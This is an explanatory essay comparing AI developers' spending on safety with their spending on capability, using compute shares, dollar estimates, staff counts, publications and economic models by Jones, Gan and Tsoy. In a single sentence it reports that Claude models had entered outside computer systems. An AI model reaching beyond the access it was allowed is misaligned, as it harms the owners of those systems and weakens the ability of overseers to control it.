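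The change is smaller than it looks, because the prospectus had already disclosed that Anthropic chose to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and the dates fit a decision made by late October to postpone a November start. The 14-day wait appears to be the main new restriction on capability work. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. On the assumptions above, each would lose 12 to 18 days of research per model, compared with 2.8 days under Anthropic's voluntary wait.

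## How safety spending compares with capability spending

Outsiders can use computing power, money, staff or publications to compare how much a developer puts into safety with how much it puts into making models more capable. The results differ, partly because each measure counts different work as safety and divides it by a different total.

### Computing power

In an unusually detailed disclosure in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the R&D compute it used from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was about 12 percent within the R&D that AI itself carried out. Safety work here includes alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Because the total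 covers R&D compute, both figures probably exclude the filters that screen customers' requests.

News reports have misreported the 12 percent figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents the two figures as a range, with 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". But both figures describe only R&D compute, and they cover more than monitoring.

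Together, the two figures also reveal something about the research that AI doesn't drive. If AI-driven research uses a share a of all R&D compute, the safety share in the rest is

(6 − 12a) / (1 − a) percent

If AI-driven research is a quarter of the total, for example, safety gets 4 percent of the rest. AI-driven research can't be more than about half of the total, because the safety work within it would then exceed 6 percent of the total by itself.

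Safety's higher share of compute in AI-driven research doesn't mean that automation favours safety. People may still launch the largest training runs themselves, which would leave much of the capability compute out of the AI-driven total. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Shares of compute don't measure this, because agents could use 12 percent of their compute on safety and still make most of their useful discoveries in capability.

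A single week is also a small sample. Anthropic runs its computers as one shared pool, so the safety share can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of R&D compute and a training run uses 40. When the run ends and those 40 units go to serving customers, R&D compute falls to 60 units and the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent. The July week also came before Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside computer systems, and before it moved engineers to security in response. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly, which will help show whether that week was typical.

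The 6 percent figure probably understates the effort that goes into safety. When compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which is why it calls the figures conservative, Soni reports. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model. A researcher may spend a month reading a model's answers and use almost no computing. Anthropic therefore warns that the compute share doesn't directly represent its overall investment in safety, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

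OpenAI has given a different kind of figure. In August 2026 it said that its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* turned this into 20 percent of AI companies' resources, though the article itself explains that OpenAI was not describing a share of its chips, budget or researchers. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools, when the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra. If the system covers a share m of the company's compute, monitoring takes up

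0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

of the new total. That is about 5 percent if it covers a quarter of the compute, 9 percent if it covers half and 17 percent if it covers everything. The cost also varies a lot with the type of work, so even the 20 percent is an approximation.

An announcement that a company has shifted compute to safety is just as hard to interpret if it doesn't say how much safety had before. A developer that moves 5 percent of its total compute to safety ends up at 6 percent if it started at 1 percent, and at 25 percent if it started at 20 percent.

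### Money

The accounts in Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allow a rough estimate of the 6 percent in dollars. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The company's three main cost categories are serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, and none of them is specific to safety work.

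R&D probably took more than half of the $8.945 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $0.64 billion for free access to Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Six percent of that is $0.36 billion, compared with $0.27 billion if R&D took only half.

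This estimate uses one week in July to represent the six-month accounting period that ended before it. It could be too high if much of the internal use had nothing to do with R&D, such as sales staff asking Claude to draft emails. The share that $0.36 billion represents also depends on the total it is compared with. The total for operating costs in this table is revenue of $16.286 billion plus the operating loss of $693 million given in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

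| Total, first half of 2026 | Amount | Estimated safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| All operating costs | $16.98 billion | 2% |

A critic of the company could therefore quote 2 percent and a defender 6 percent for the same work. Taken literally, Ghaffary's wording applies 6 to 12 percent to all of Anthropic's computing, which would give $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

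Salaries would add relatively little. Anthropic had 119 safety staff, according to a March 2026 count. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for engineers, they would cost about $30 million over six months, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of compute. Even four times as many people would cost only $120 million. Any measure in dollars will therefore mostly reflect how compute is allocated, and may miss a large change in safety staffing.

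The computing bill can also understate what Anthropic gives up by doing safety work. The company says it has consistently had more customer demand than it has computing to serve. In the first half of the year, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, using the $0.36 billion of safety compute to serve more customers would have brought in about $2.4 billion. That is an upper limit, since the extra customers might have paid less and some of the computers might not have suited the work. The same reasoning applies to capability research, which uses far more of the same scarce computers.

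### Staff

AI developers publish even less about their safety staff than about their compute. The columnist Olson (2026) couldn't get headcounts from them for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to the version of the column in Mint, it identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 percent of the four companies' estimated 11,000 or more employees.

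OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but declined to give their own. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable, because an engineer who spends half her time on safeguards may not mention safety on her LinkedIn profile. But the companies have refused to publish the records that would settle the matter, so outsiders have to rely on LinkedIn.

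The count could also be too high in places. Glass.ai looked broadly for safety staff, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they find. It also counted people working on security or on preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. Someone interested only in catastrophic risks would want a narrower count.

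The figure of 11,000 employees is also a poor measure of capability staff, since it includes lawyers, salespeople and everyone else. If half of the employees worked in research and engineering and all the safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 6.8 percent of that group. Glass.ai would have to have missed nine out of every ten safety staff for them to make up a third of all employees. That seems unlikely even with a weak method, so the count supports the claim that safety staff are a minority, but not a precise percentage.

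The March count of 119 is also out of date. Anthropic has since redirected about 150 product engineers to security, so its safety staff has more than doubled if protecting the model's weights counts as safety work. It does under the definition used here, and Glass.ai also included staff who keep AI tools secure.

Even a perfect count wouldn't measure results. Olson notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, and that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. She uses these cases to argue that companies win a lot of attention with small humanitarian efforts, but they also show that a small team can have a large effect if it has good ideas and enough support. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, which would be a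 better measure of effort. If an engineer spends half her time on safeguards, only that half would count.

### Publications

Developers' publications are public and anyone can count them, as Finke did in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's publications changed over time.

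The safety share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI by their recent output alone might rank them equally, though the 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. He described the study as accurate but said that what it measured had a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

The rounding alone can distort the result. If a company publishes ten papers and the model gives each a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers is four, but the method counts none. Papers that serve both safety and capability are especially likely to have ambiguous titles.

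The selection of posts causes a larger problem. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site that Finke hadn't searched. His Anthropic figures are therefore too low, and some of the decline may reflect a change in where the company published rather than in what it studied. DeepMind's index includes much scientific research unrelated to frontier language models, which lowers its safety share. Each item also counts once, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year.

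Another commenter argued that no public data could fix the study, because frontier developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. The effect can be large. If s is the true safety share of research, and developers publish a fraction p of their safety work and r of their other work, the published share is

s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·r)

Suppose a company devotes 6 percent of its research to safety, and publishes half of that but only 5 percent of its other research. Safety then makes up 39 percent of its publications. If the company cuts the 5 percent to 2.5 percent, safety's share of publications rises to 56 percent, even though the research itself hasn't changed. These publication rates are invented, but they show why a rising share of safety papers may be a sign of secrecy.

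### How joint work changes the ratio

All of these measures depend on how one classifies work that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as instruction training and tools for finding out why a model gives wrong answers.

The choice can be written as a weight. If S is the compute for safety alone, J the compute for joint work and K the compute for capability alone, the safety share is

(S + wJ) / (S + J + K)

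where w is the part of the joint work that counts as safety. Anthropic sets w to zero for work that serves both aims equally. The following table shows how much the weight matters for an invented developer with 6 units of S, 14 of J and 80 of K.

| How the developer counts joint work | Safety share | Units of capability work per unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| All as capability | 6% | 15.7 |
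| Half and half | 13% | 6.7 |
| All as safety | 20% | 4 |

The developer does the same research in all three rows. Anthropic's rule is the cautious choice for a company that wants to avoid overstating its safety work, but staff still have to decide whether a project serves both aims equally or leans slightly towards safety. A slight lean could move the whole project from one column to the other. If a developer published J along with its safety share, readers could apply whichever weight they preferred.

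The safety tax would be smaller than the first row because it leaves out spending that an unsafe version would also have needed. If business customers would have insisted on 2 of the 6 units, perhaps for proof that the model was reliable, concern about wider harm accounts for only 4 percent. A 6 percent share can therefore understate all the work that improves safety and still overstate what safety costs the company.

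### Testing the 10,000-to-1 claim

People who think safety is neglected sometimes say that the industry spends $10,000 on capability for every dollar it spends on safety. Nobody can check this claim directly without a list of what counts as capability spending and what counts as safety spending, but we can test its implications.

At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the $5.93 billion that Anthropic used for training, research and internal use would correspond to about $0.6 million of safety work in six months, enough for about two engineers at the assumed salary. Anthropic's own compute figures imply a ratio of about 16 to 1. Anthropic measured those figures itself, but 10,000 to 1 would be right only if it had overstated its safety work by a factor of more than 600.

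The staff count gives a similar result for the four companies together. At $500,000 each, the 373 people would cost about $187 million a year, excluding computing. Ten thousand times that is $1.9 trillion a year, while all of Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres are worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cites.

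The claim could still be true if it counted much less as safety spending and much more as AI spending, for example by comparing grants for independent research on preventing human extinction with all global investment in AI, including data centres that serve customers. That comparison might fairly show how little money outside researchers have, but it describes developers' spending badly. It also weakens a case that the better figures already support, since 16 to 1 is still a large imbalance.

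### Promises of 20 percent and a third

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

That wording described a fixed amount of compute, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI might later own. A company could keep such a promise while the safety share of its compute fell sharply. Suppose it has secured 100 units and promises 20 of them to safety over four years. If it uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use every year, it will use 1,500 in total, of which the 20 units are only 1.3 percent.

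OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept even the smaller promise. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company declined the team's requests for compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's requests for comment. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it, and both of its leaders left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

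Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't fit with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That suggests the problem was partly priorities, not only a shortage of chips.

The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Fortune that a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. Some research of this kind is cheap, as Anthropic's $18,000 experiment with AI agents showed, but testing whether a method works on production-scale models takes far more compute. Safety research usually needs less compute, perhaps partly because safety researchers have been able to get so little.

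Also in 2023, a group of AI researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. That target can require almost the same amount as OpenAI's 20 percent, which applied to all compute rather than just R&D. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, 20 percent of all compute would have been $1.79 billion, or about 30 percent of the compute it used for training, research and internal purposes.

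A developer that spends most of its R&D budget on computing can't raise safety's share of that budget to a third by hiring alone. Suppose computing makes up 80 percent of R&D spending and salaries 20 percent, and safety gets 6 percent of the computing. Even if every R&D employee worked on safety, safety's share would be only about 25 percent.

Anthropic could raise the safety share of its R&D compute to a third in three ways. If it had moved existing compute from capability work to safety in the first half of 2026, its bill would have stayed the same, but capability work would have lost about 29 percent of its compute. If it had kept all its capability work and bought more compute for safety, it would have needed another $2.4 billion, and its operating loss would have risen from $0.7 billion to about $3.1 billion. It might not have found that much compute to buy, since it was already short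 of compute for its customers. The third way is to count more joint work as safety, which would cost nothing but would not make any model safer.

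## How much safety spending would be worth its cost

Neither Anthropic's 6 percent nor the proposed third of R&D budgets is based on an estimate of what the money would achieve. Economists work out how much spending is justified by imagining a planner who counts everyone's costs and benefits, including those a company would leave out of its accounts.

### The planner's condition

Let x be spending on safety, p(x) the probability of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and L the loss in dollars if it happens. The planner wants the smallest possible total of

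x + p(x)·L

If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the total is lowest where one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−p′(x)·L = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability per extra dollar. It is negative when spending helps, so the formula has a minus sign. The planner should spend the next dollar if it prevents $3 of expected harm, but stop if it prevents only 50 cents, even if every earlier dollar was excellent value.

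Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 2 percent chance of happening, and each billion dollars of safety work halves the remaining risk. The first billion prevents $10 billion of expected loss, the second $5 billion, the third $2.5 billion and the fourth $1.25 billion. The fifth would prevent only $0.6 billion, so the right budget is $4 billion. Doubling the loss to $2 trillion would justify only one more billion. But if the first billion lowered the risk only from 2 percent to 1.98 percent, it would prevent $0.2 billion of expected loss, less than it cost, and the right budget would be zero. The budget therefore depends on how much the spending reduces the risk as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be.

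### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to the United States. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

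per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For 340 million Americans it comes to $34 trillion.

The most the country should pay to remove the whole risk can't serve as a budget, because it doesn't account for how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose two programmes each cost $1,000 per person. One cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which is worth $10,000 per person. The other cuts it from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, which is worth $100 per person. The planner should fund the first and reject the second, although the danger and the value of life are the same for both.

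The economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides dated 2023 (apparently a mistake for 2025), rewrites Jones's condition as 1/$10 million = −δ′(x), where δ is the risk of extinction. Under this condition, Americans should keep spending until another dollar from each of them lowers the risk by only one in ten million. A $1 billion programme is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 3.4 million. That is a low bar, but no experiment could detect a change that small.

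Jones therefore has to assume how well spending works. In his model, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't happen at the end of a decade, and its probability is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He also lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million, since the average American would be ten years older by then. The model's answer is that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

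Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The average optimal spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. About 65 percent of the runs gave at least 1 percent, and a third gave zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. That is over 400 times the estimated annual cost of Anthropic's safety compute.

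### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 per person each year adds up to about $134,000 over ten years. Removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000, but this spending removes only a third of it, which is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar from each person in the baseline lowers the risk by about one in 25 million, which is worth roughly 40 cents, so the best budget would be zero. The last column of the table shows the same correction for some of Jones's other cases.

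| Case | Jones's answer, share of GDP per year | Expected loss prevented by the first dollar, if every year counts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Catastrophe after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% | $0.25 |
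| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.27 |

Only the last case would justify any spending. But a higher risk would make large budgets worthwhile again. At a risk of 5 percent, with everything else as in the baseline, the corrected model gives a budget of about 8 percent of GDP a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases. That conclusion seems to require either a higher risk than his baseline or safety work that achieves much more per dollar.

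Jones's main results place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. People who value future generations should want to spend even more, as the last row shows.

Societies may also care less about extinction than the $10 million figure implies. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to reduce the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 12 in a million. That spending would make sense if a life were worth about $0.75 million, less than a tenth of the value Jones uses. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000.

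Chevalier's estimate relies on a guess that the programme has halved the risk, and it reflects what governments spend, which may differ from what they should spend. Spending is low partly because asteroid defence is a public good, so each country can let others pay for it. She expects the same problem with AI, though she agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

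When computing power is scarce, safety work takes it away from other uses as well as costing money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the compute for extra safety research should come from. Gan models one developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 45 percent in serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. In the model, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how late any level of capability can arrive, then looks for the lowest probability of catastrophe within those limits.

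The danger at any moment is

(h + k·v)·e^(−S)

where h is the danger per month of having a model at the current level, k is the danger of each further step in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. If the danger adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If the developer takes compute for safety work from customers, they get less service and capability advances on its original schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level but also keeps the developer longer at levels that are already dangerous. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from research reduces H by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

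But slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed when capability research finishes. Which source is better therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Reduction in H per unit of service lost |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it later frees | 0.062 |
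| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.111 |

Compute for safety work can come from customers or from capability research, which would then finish later. Taking it from customers loses less value if they could use more than 63.5 percent of compute once capability research ends. Below that share, some of it should come from capability research. Gan values service by the square root of the compute behind it, and customers have 35.2 percent of compute in the allocation Gan uses for the comparison. Finishing capability research therefore has to raise the value of customers' service by √(63.5/35.2) − 1, or 34 percent, before delaying it loses more value than taking compute from customers.

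The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra service loses its value faster than the square root implies, the threshold can exceed 100 percent, so that taking compute from research always loses less value than taking it from service. The same happens if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability work. But that share includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

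### What the falls from 75 to 51 percent and 25 to 14 percent mean

In Gan's main results, customers can lose 11.5 percent of their service over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The best plan that takes compute only from customers devotes more than a third of all compute to safety at the start and brings that share back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Putting more into safety early works best because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. In the first case, a constant safety share would lower it only to 58 percent.

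These figures follow from Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured such a fall. The two results also aren't independent, because the plan cuts H by the same 49 percent in both. The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The project also judged that stricter safety rules would lower the 75 percent to 40. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match that drop. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the same kind of plan would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the AI reaches its final level. In a test with fixed shares in which the danger continued, the probability of catastrophe was 99 percent.

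Gan chose the limit of two months' lost service in advance, so the model doesn't determine whether that is the right amount to give up. The planner's condition offers a rough check. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, two months' service is worth about $12 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones, giving up that service is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of all Americans being killed by at least about one in 290,000. Customers may value the service at more than they pay for it, but even at ten times the price, the required reduction would be only about one in 29,000. Gan's plan could therefore be far less effective than it is in the model and still be worth its cost.

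### If nobody knows the risk

Lashkari points out that surveys of AI researchers can be biased by things like overconfidence and the wording of questions. He adds that investment in safety is harder to define than the response to Covid-19, which Jones uses as a comparison.

Trying many values, as Jones did, shows how much the answer depends on them. A planner who doesn't know which values are right has to average the benefit of the next dollar across all the runs, rather than average the best budgets from each run. Suppose the next dollar prevents $5 of harm in a third of the runs and none in the rest. The best budget is zero in most runs, but the planner should still spend the dollar because it prevents $1.67 of harm on average.

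A planner who distrusts the probabilities altogether could prepare for the worst plausible case, an approach Lashkari raises. If that case is a large risk, the approach justifies heavy spending when money can reduce the risk and none when it can't.

Uncertainty matters less in deciding who should give up compute. In Gan's model, changing the starting probability doesn't move the threshold, because it changes the value of both sources by the same proportion. Gan also tested fixed shares that a regulator would have to choose before learning how well safety research works. At the baseline budget, these shares came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed choice an informed regulator could make, as long as safety research didn't also advance capability. Not knowing how well the research works is therefore a weak reason to delay the decision, at least within the range of possibilities Gan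 tried.

### Can the field use the money?

At an assumed $500,000 per person, $310 billion a year would pay for 620,000 people, while the frontier developers' known safety staff number in the hundreds. A commenter in *If you spend 8000 times less on AI alignment*, an online forum discussion, writes, "Money is useless without something to spend it on." In the planner's condition, p′(x) approaches zero as good projects run out, and further spending then achieves almost nothing, however large L is.

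The field may also be unable to grow fast enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that it could use $5 billion well this year and could expand by 50 percent every year as it trained more people. It would reach $310 billion in just over ten years, after Jones's decade had ended. Nobody appears to have published real figures. A useful study would measure how many good projects go unfunded and how quickly returns diminish as budgets grow. Gan simply assumes steep diminishing returns, so that doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

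A shortage of researchers limits some kinds of safety work more than others. A developer can buy more monitoring, security and testing without first finding people who have new research ideas, and AI agents can already do some experiments cheaply. Even if the field could use only a tenth of Jones's 1 percent, that would be $31 billion a year, more than 40 times the estimate for Anthropic's safety compute. I think the limit on useful spending is a much better reason to raise budgets in stages and measure the results than to keep them where they are.

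### When safety work speeds up capability

Some safety research makes models more useful and brings dangerous capabilities closer. The effect of another dollar then has two parts:

change in risk = effect of more safety knowledge + effect of faster capability

Safety research can raise AI risk as well as lower it. If it raises the risk more than it lowers it, it would be a bad investment even if it were free. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that spending can only lower the risk. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post whose title claims the field needs over a thousand times its current funding, observes that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. These accusations are evidence of disagreement within the field, not of harm.

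In Gan's model, safety research can also advance capability, and this side effect matters far more than uncertainty about how productive the research is. If customers can later use all the freed compute, the regulator's fixed shares can be up to 5.9 percentage points worse than the best informed choice, compared with 0.15 points without the side effect. This is because faster capability progress means less delay, so customers lose less service and the regulator could have chosen more safety research.

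That reassurance depends on a regulator who controls all of the developer's compute and can use the savings for safety. A developer in a race might keep the extra speed instead. In either case, it would help to know in advance whether safety research also advances capability. In Gan's model, knowing this would eliminate the 5.9-point loss.

### The value of benefits that arrive later

AI could also save lives and raise incomes, so slowing it down has a cost that Jones's spending model leaves out. The planner can add it to the condition:

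−p′(x)·L = 1 + B·m

where B is the value of the benefits lost in each month of delay and m is the number of months that another dollar of safety spending adds.

Suppose advanced AI would lower everyone's annual risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Each month of delay would then add one in 12,000 to every person's risk of death. On that basis alone, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 12,000. It could easily do that in Gan's 75 percent scenario. If the total risk were one in 10,000, the delay would have to remove most of it.

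Longer lives are a stronger reason to hurry AI development than higher incomes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth justifies the risk of extinction only if people expect AI to help them live much longer or would value each doubling of their income almost as much as the last. For people who are already comfortable and would value another doubling much less, growth is poor compensation for a chance of dying. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of that model written for the effective altruism community, adds that the case for accepting high risk is weaker still if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

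Delay may also prolong danger. Some economists argue that faster progress can reduce total risk by bringing forward the technology that makes people safe. Gan's model includes a version of this effect, since a slower developer spends more months at each dangerous level. In the model, delay still reduces total risk unless safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline. Below that level, the longer exposure outweighs the extra time to learn, and taking compute from customers reduces risk more than delay does.

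Some safety work causes no delay. Gan's reduction from 75 to 51 percent leaves every capability date unchanged, because customers give up all of the compute. For this kind of work m is zero, so postponing the benefits of advanced AI is not a reason to oppose it.

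## What the market gives developers reason to pay for

A developer mainly counts its own losses, unlike the planner in the previous section, who counts everyone's. It has a commercial reason to pay for safety work that protects it from losses or that customers will pay for, but much less reason to prevent harm to other people.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm. Without it, the developer would bear $6 million of the harm, mostly through lost customers and repairs, and other people would bear the rest. The measure would leave society $20 million better off overall, but the developer $4 million worse off. The developer will pay for it only if the safer product brings in at least $4 million more profit from customers, or if its own share of the harm rises from a fifth to a third.

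The developer's version of the planner's condition is

θ·h + r = 1

where h is the harm that the next dollar prevents, θ is the share of it that the developer would bear, and r is the extra profit that dollar brings in from customers. With θ at a fifth and r at zero, the developer stops once another dollar prevents less than $5 of harm, while the planner continues until it prevents only $1. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the budget would fall from $4 billion to at most $2 billion.

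θ varies with the kind of harm. It is high for an outage, which drives away the developer's own customers, and close to zero for a fake sexual image of someone who never used the product. It is also low for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because a company can't lose more than it has. r depends on what customers notice and care about. A business will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its clients. It has little reason to pay for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, and no easy way to check that it got one.

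### When buyers pay for safety

Competition can increase safety spending if the companies that buy access to a model suffer when it fails. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot and lose their reputation if it gives customers bad legal advice. Events happen in this order:

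1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of useful safety data behind the firm's version of the model, from the provider and the firm together. The cost that no training can remove is a, while b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly it reduces them. A firm that does its own training adds data until

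N = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by a dollar. With β at 1, N grows with the square root of b, so accidents have to become four times as costly before the firm doubles its safety data.

Competition affects this choice through A. If one travel agency makes its chatbot safer, its cost per booking falls and it sells more, partly by taking bookings from its rivals. The bookings it takes from them raise its own profit but add nothing to the industry's total profit. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending to maximise joint profit.

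The table shows the results of Tsoy's formulas for products halfway between unrelated and identical, with β set to 1. Market welfare is profits plus what consumers gain from the products.

| Number of firms | Safety level each firm chooses (two firms = 100) | Level that maximises joint profit | Level that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

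In every row, the firms choose more safety than would maximise their joint profit. But the chosen level falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. Tsoy's result compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, so it doesn't mean that adding competitors makes products safer.

The provider has a weaker incentive. In the basic model, it loses nothing directly from accidents and profits from safety only through the fee. Suppose more training would be worth $1 million to each of ten firms, and the provider has enough bargaining power to capture half of that. It would collect $5 million, so it wouldn't do training that costs $7 million, even though the firms would gain $10 million. Together, the firms would be willing to pay the missing $2 million, but each bargains alone and only after the provider has finished training.

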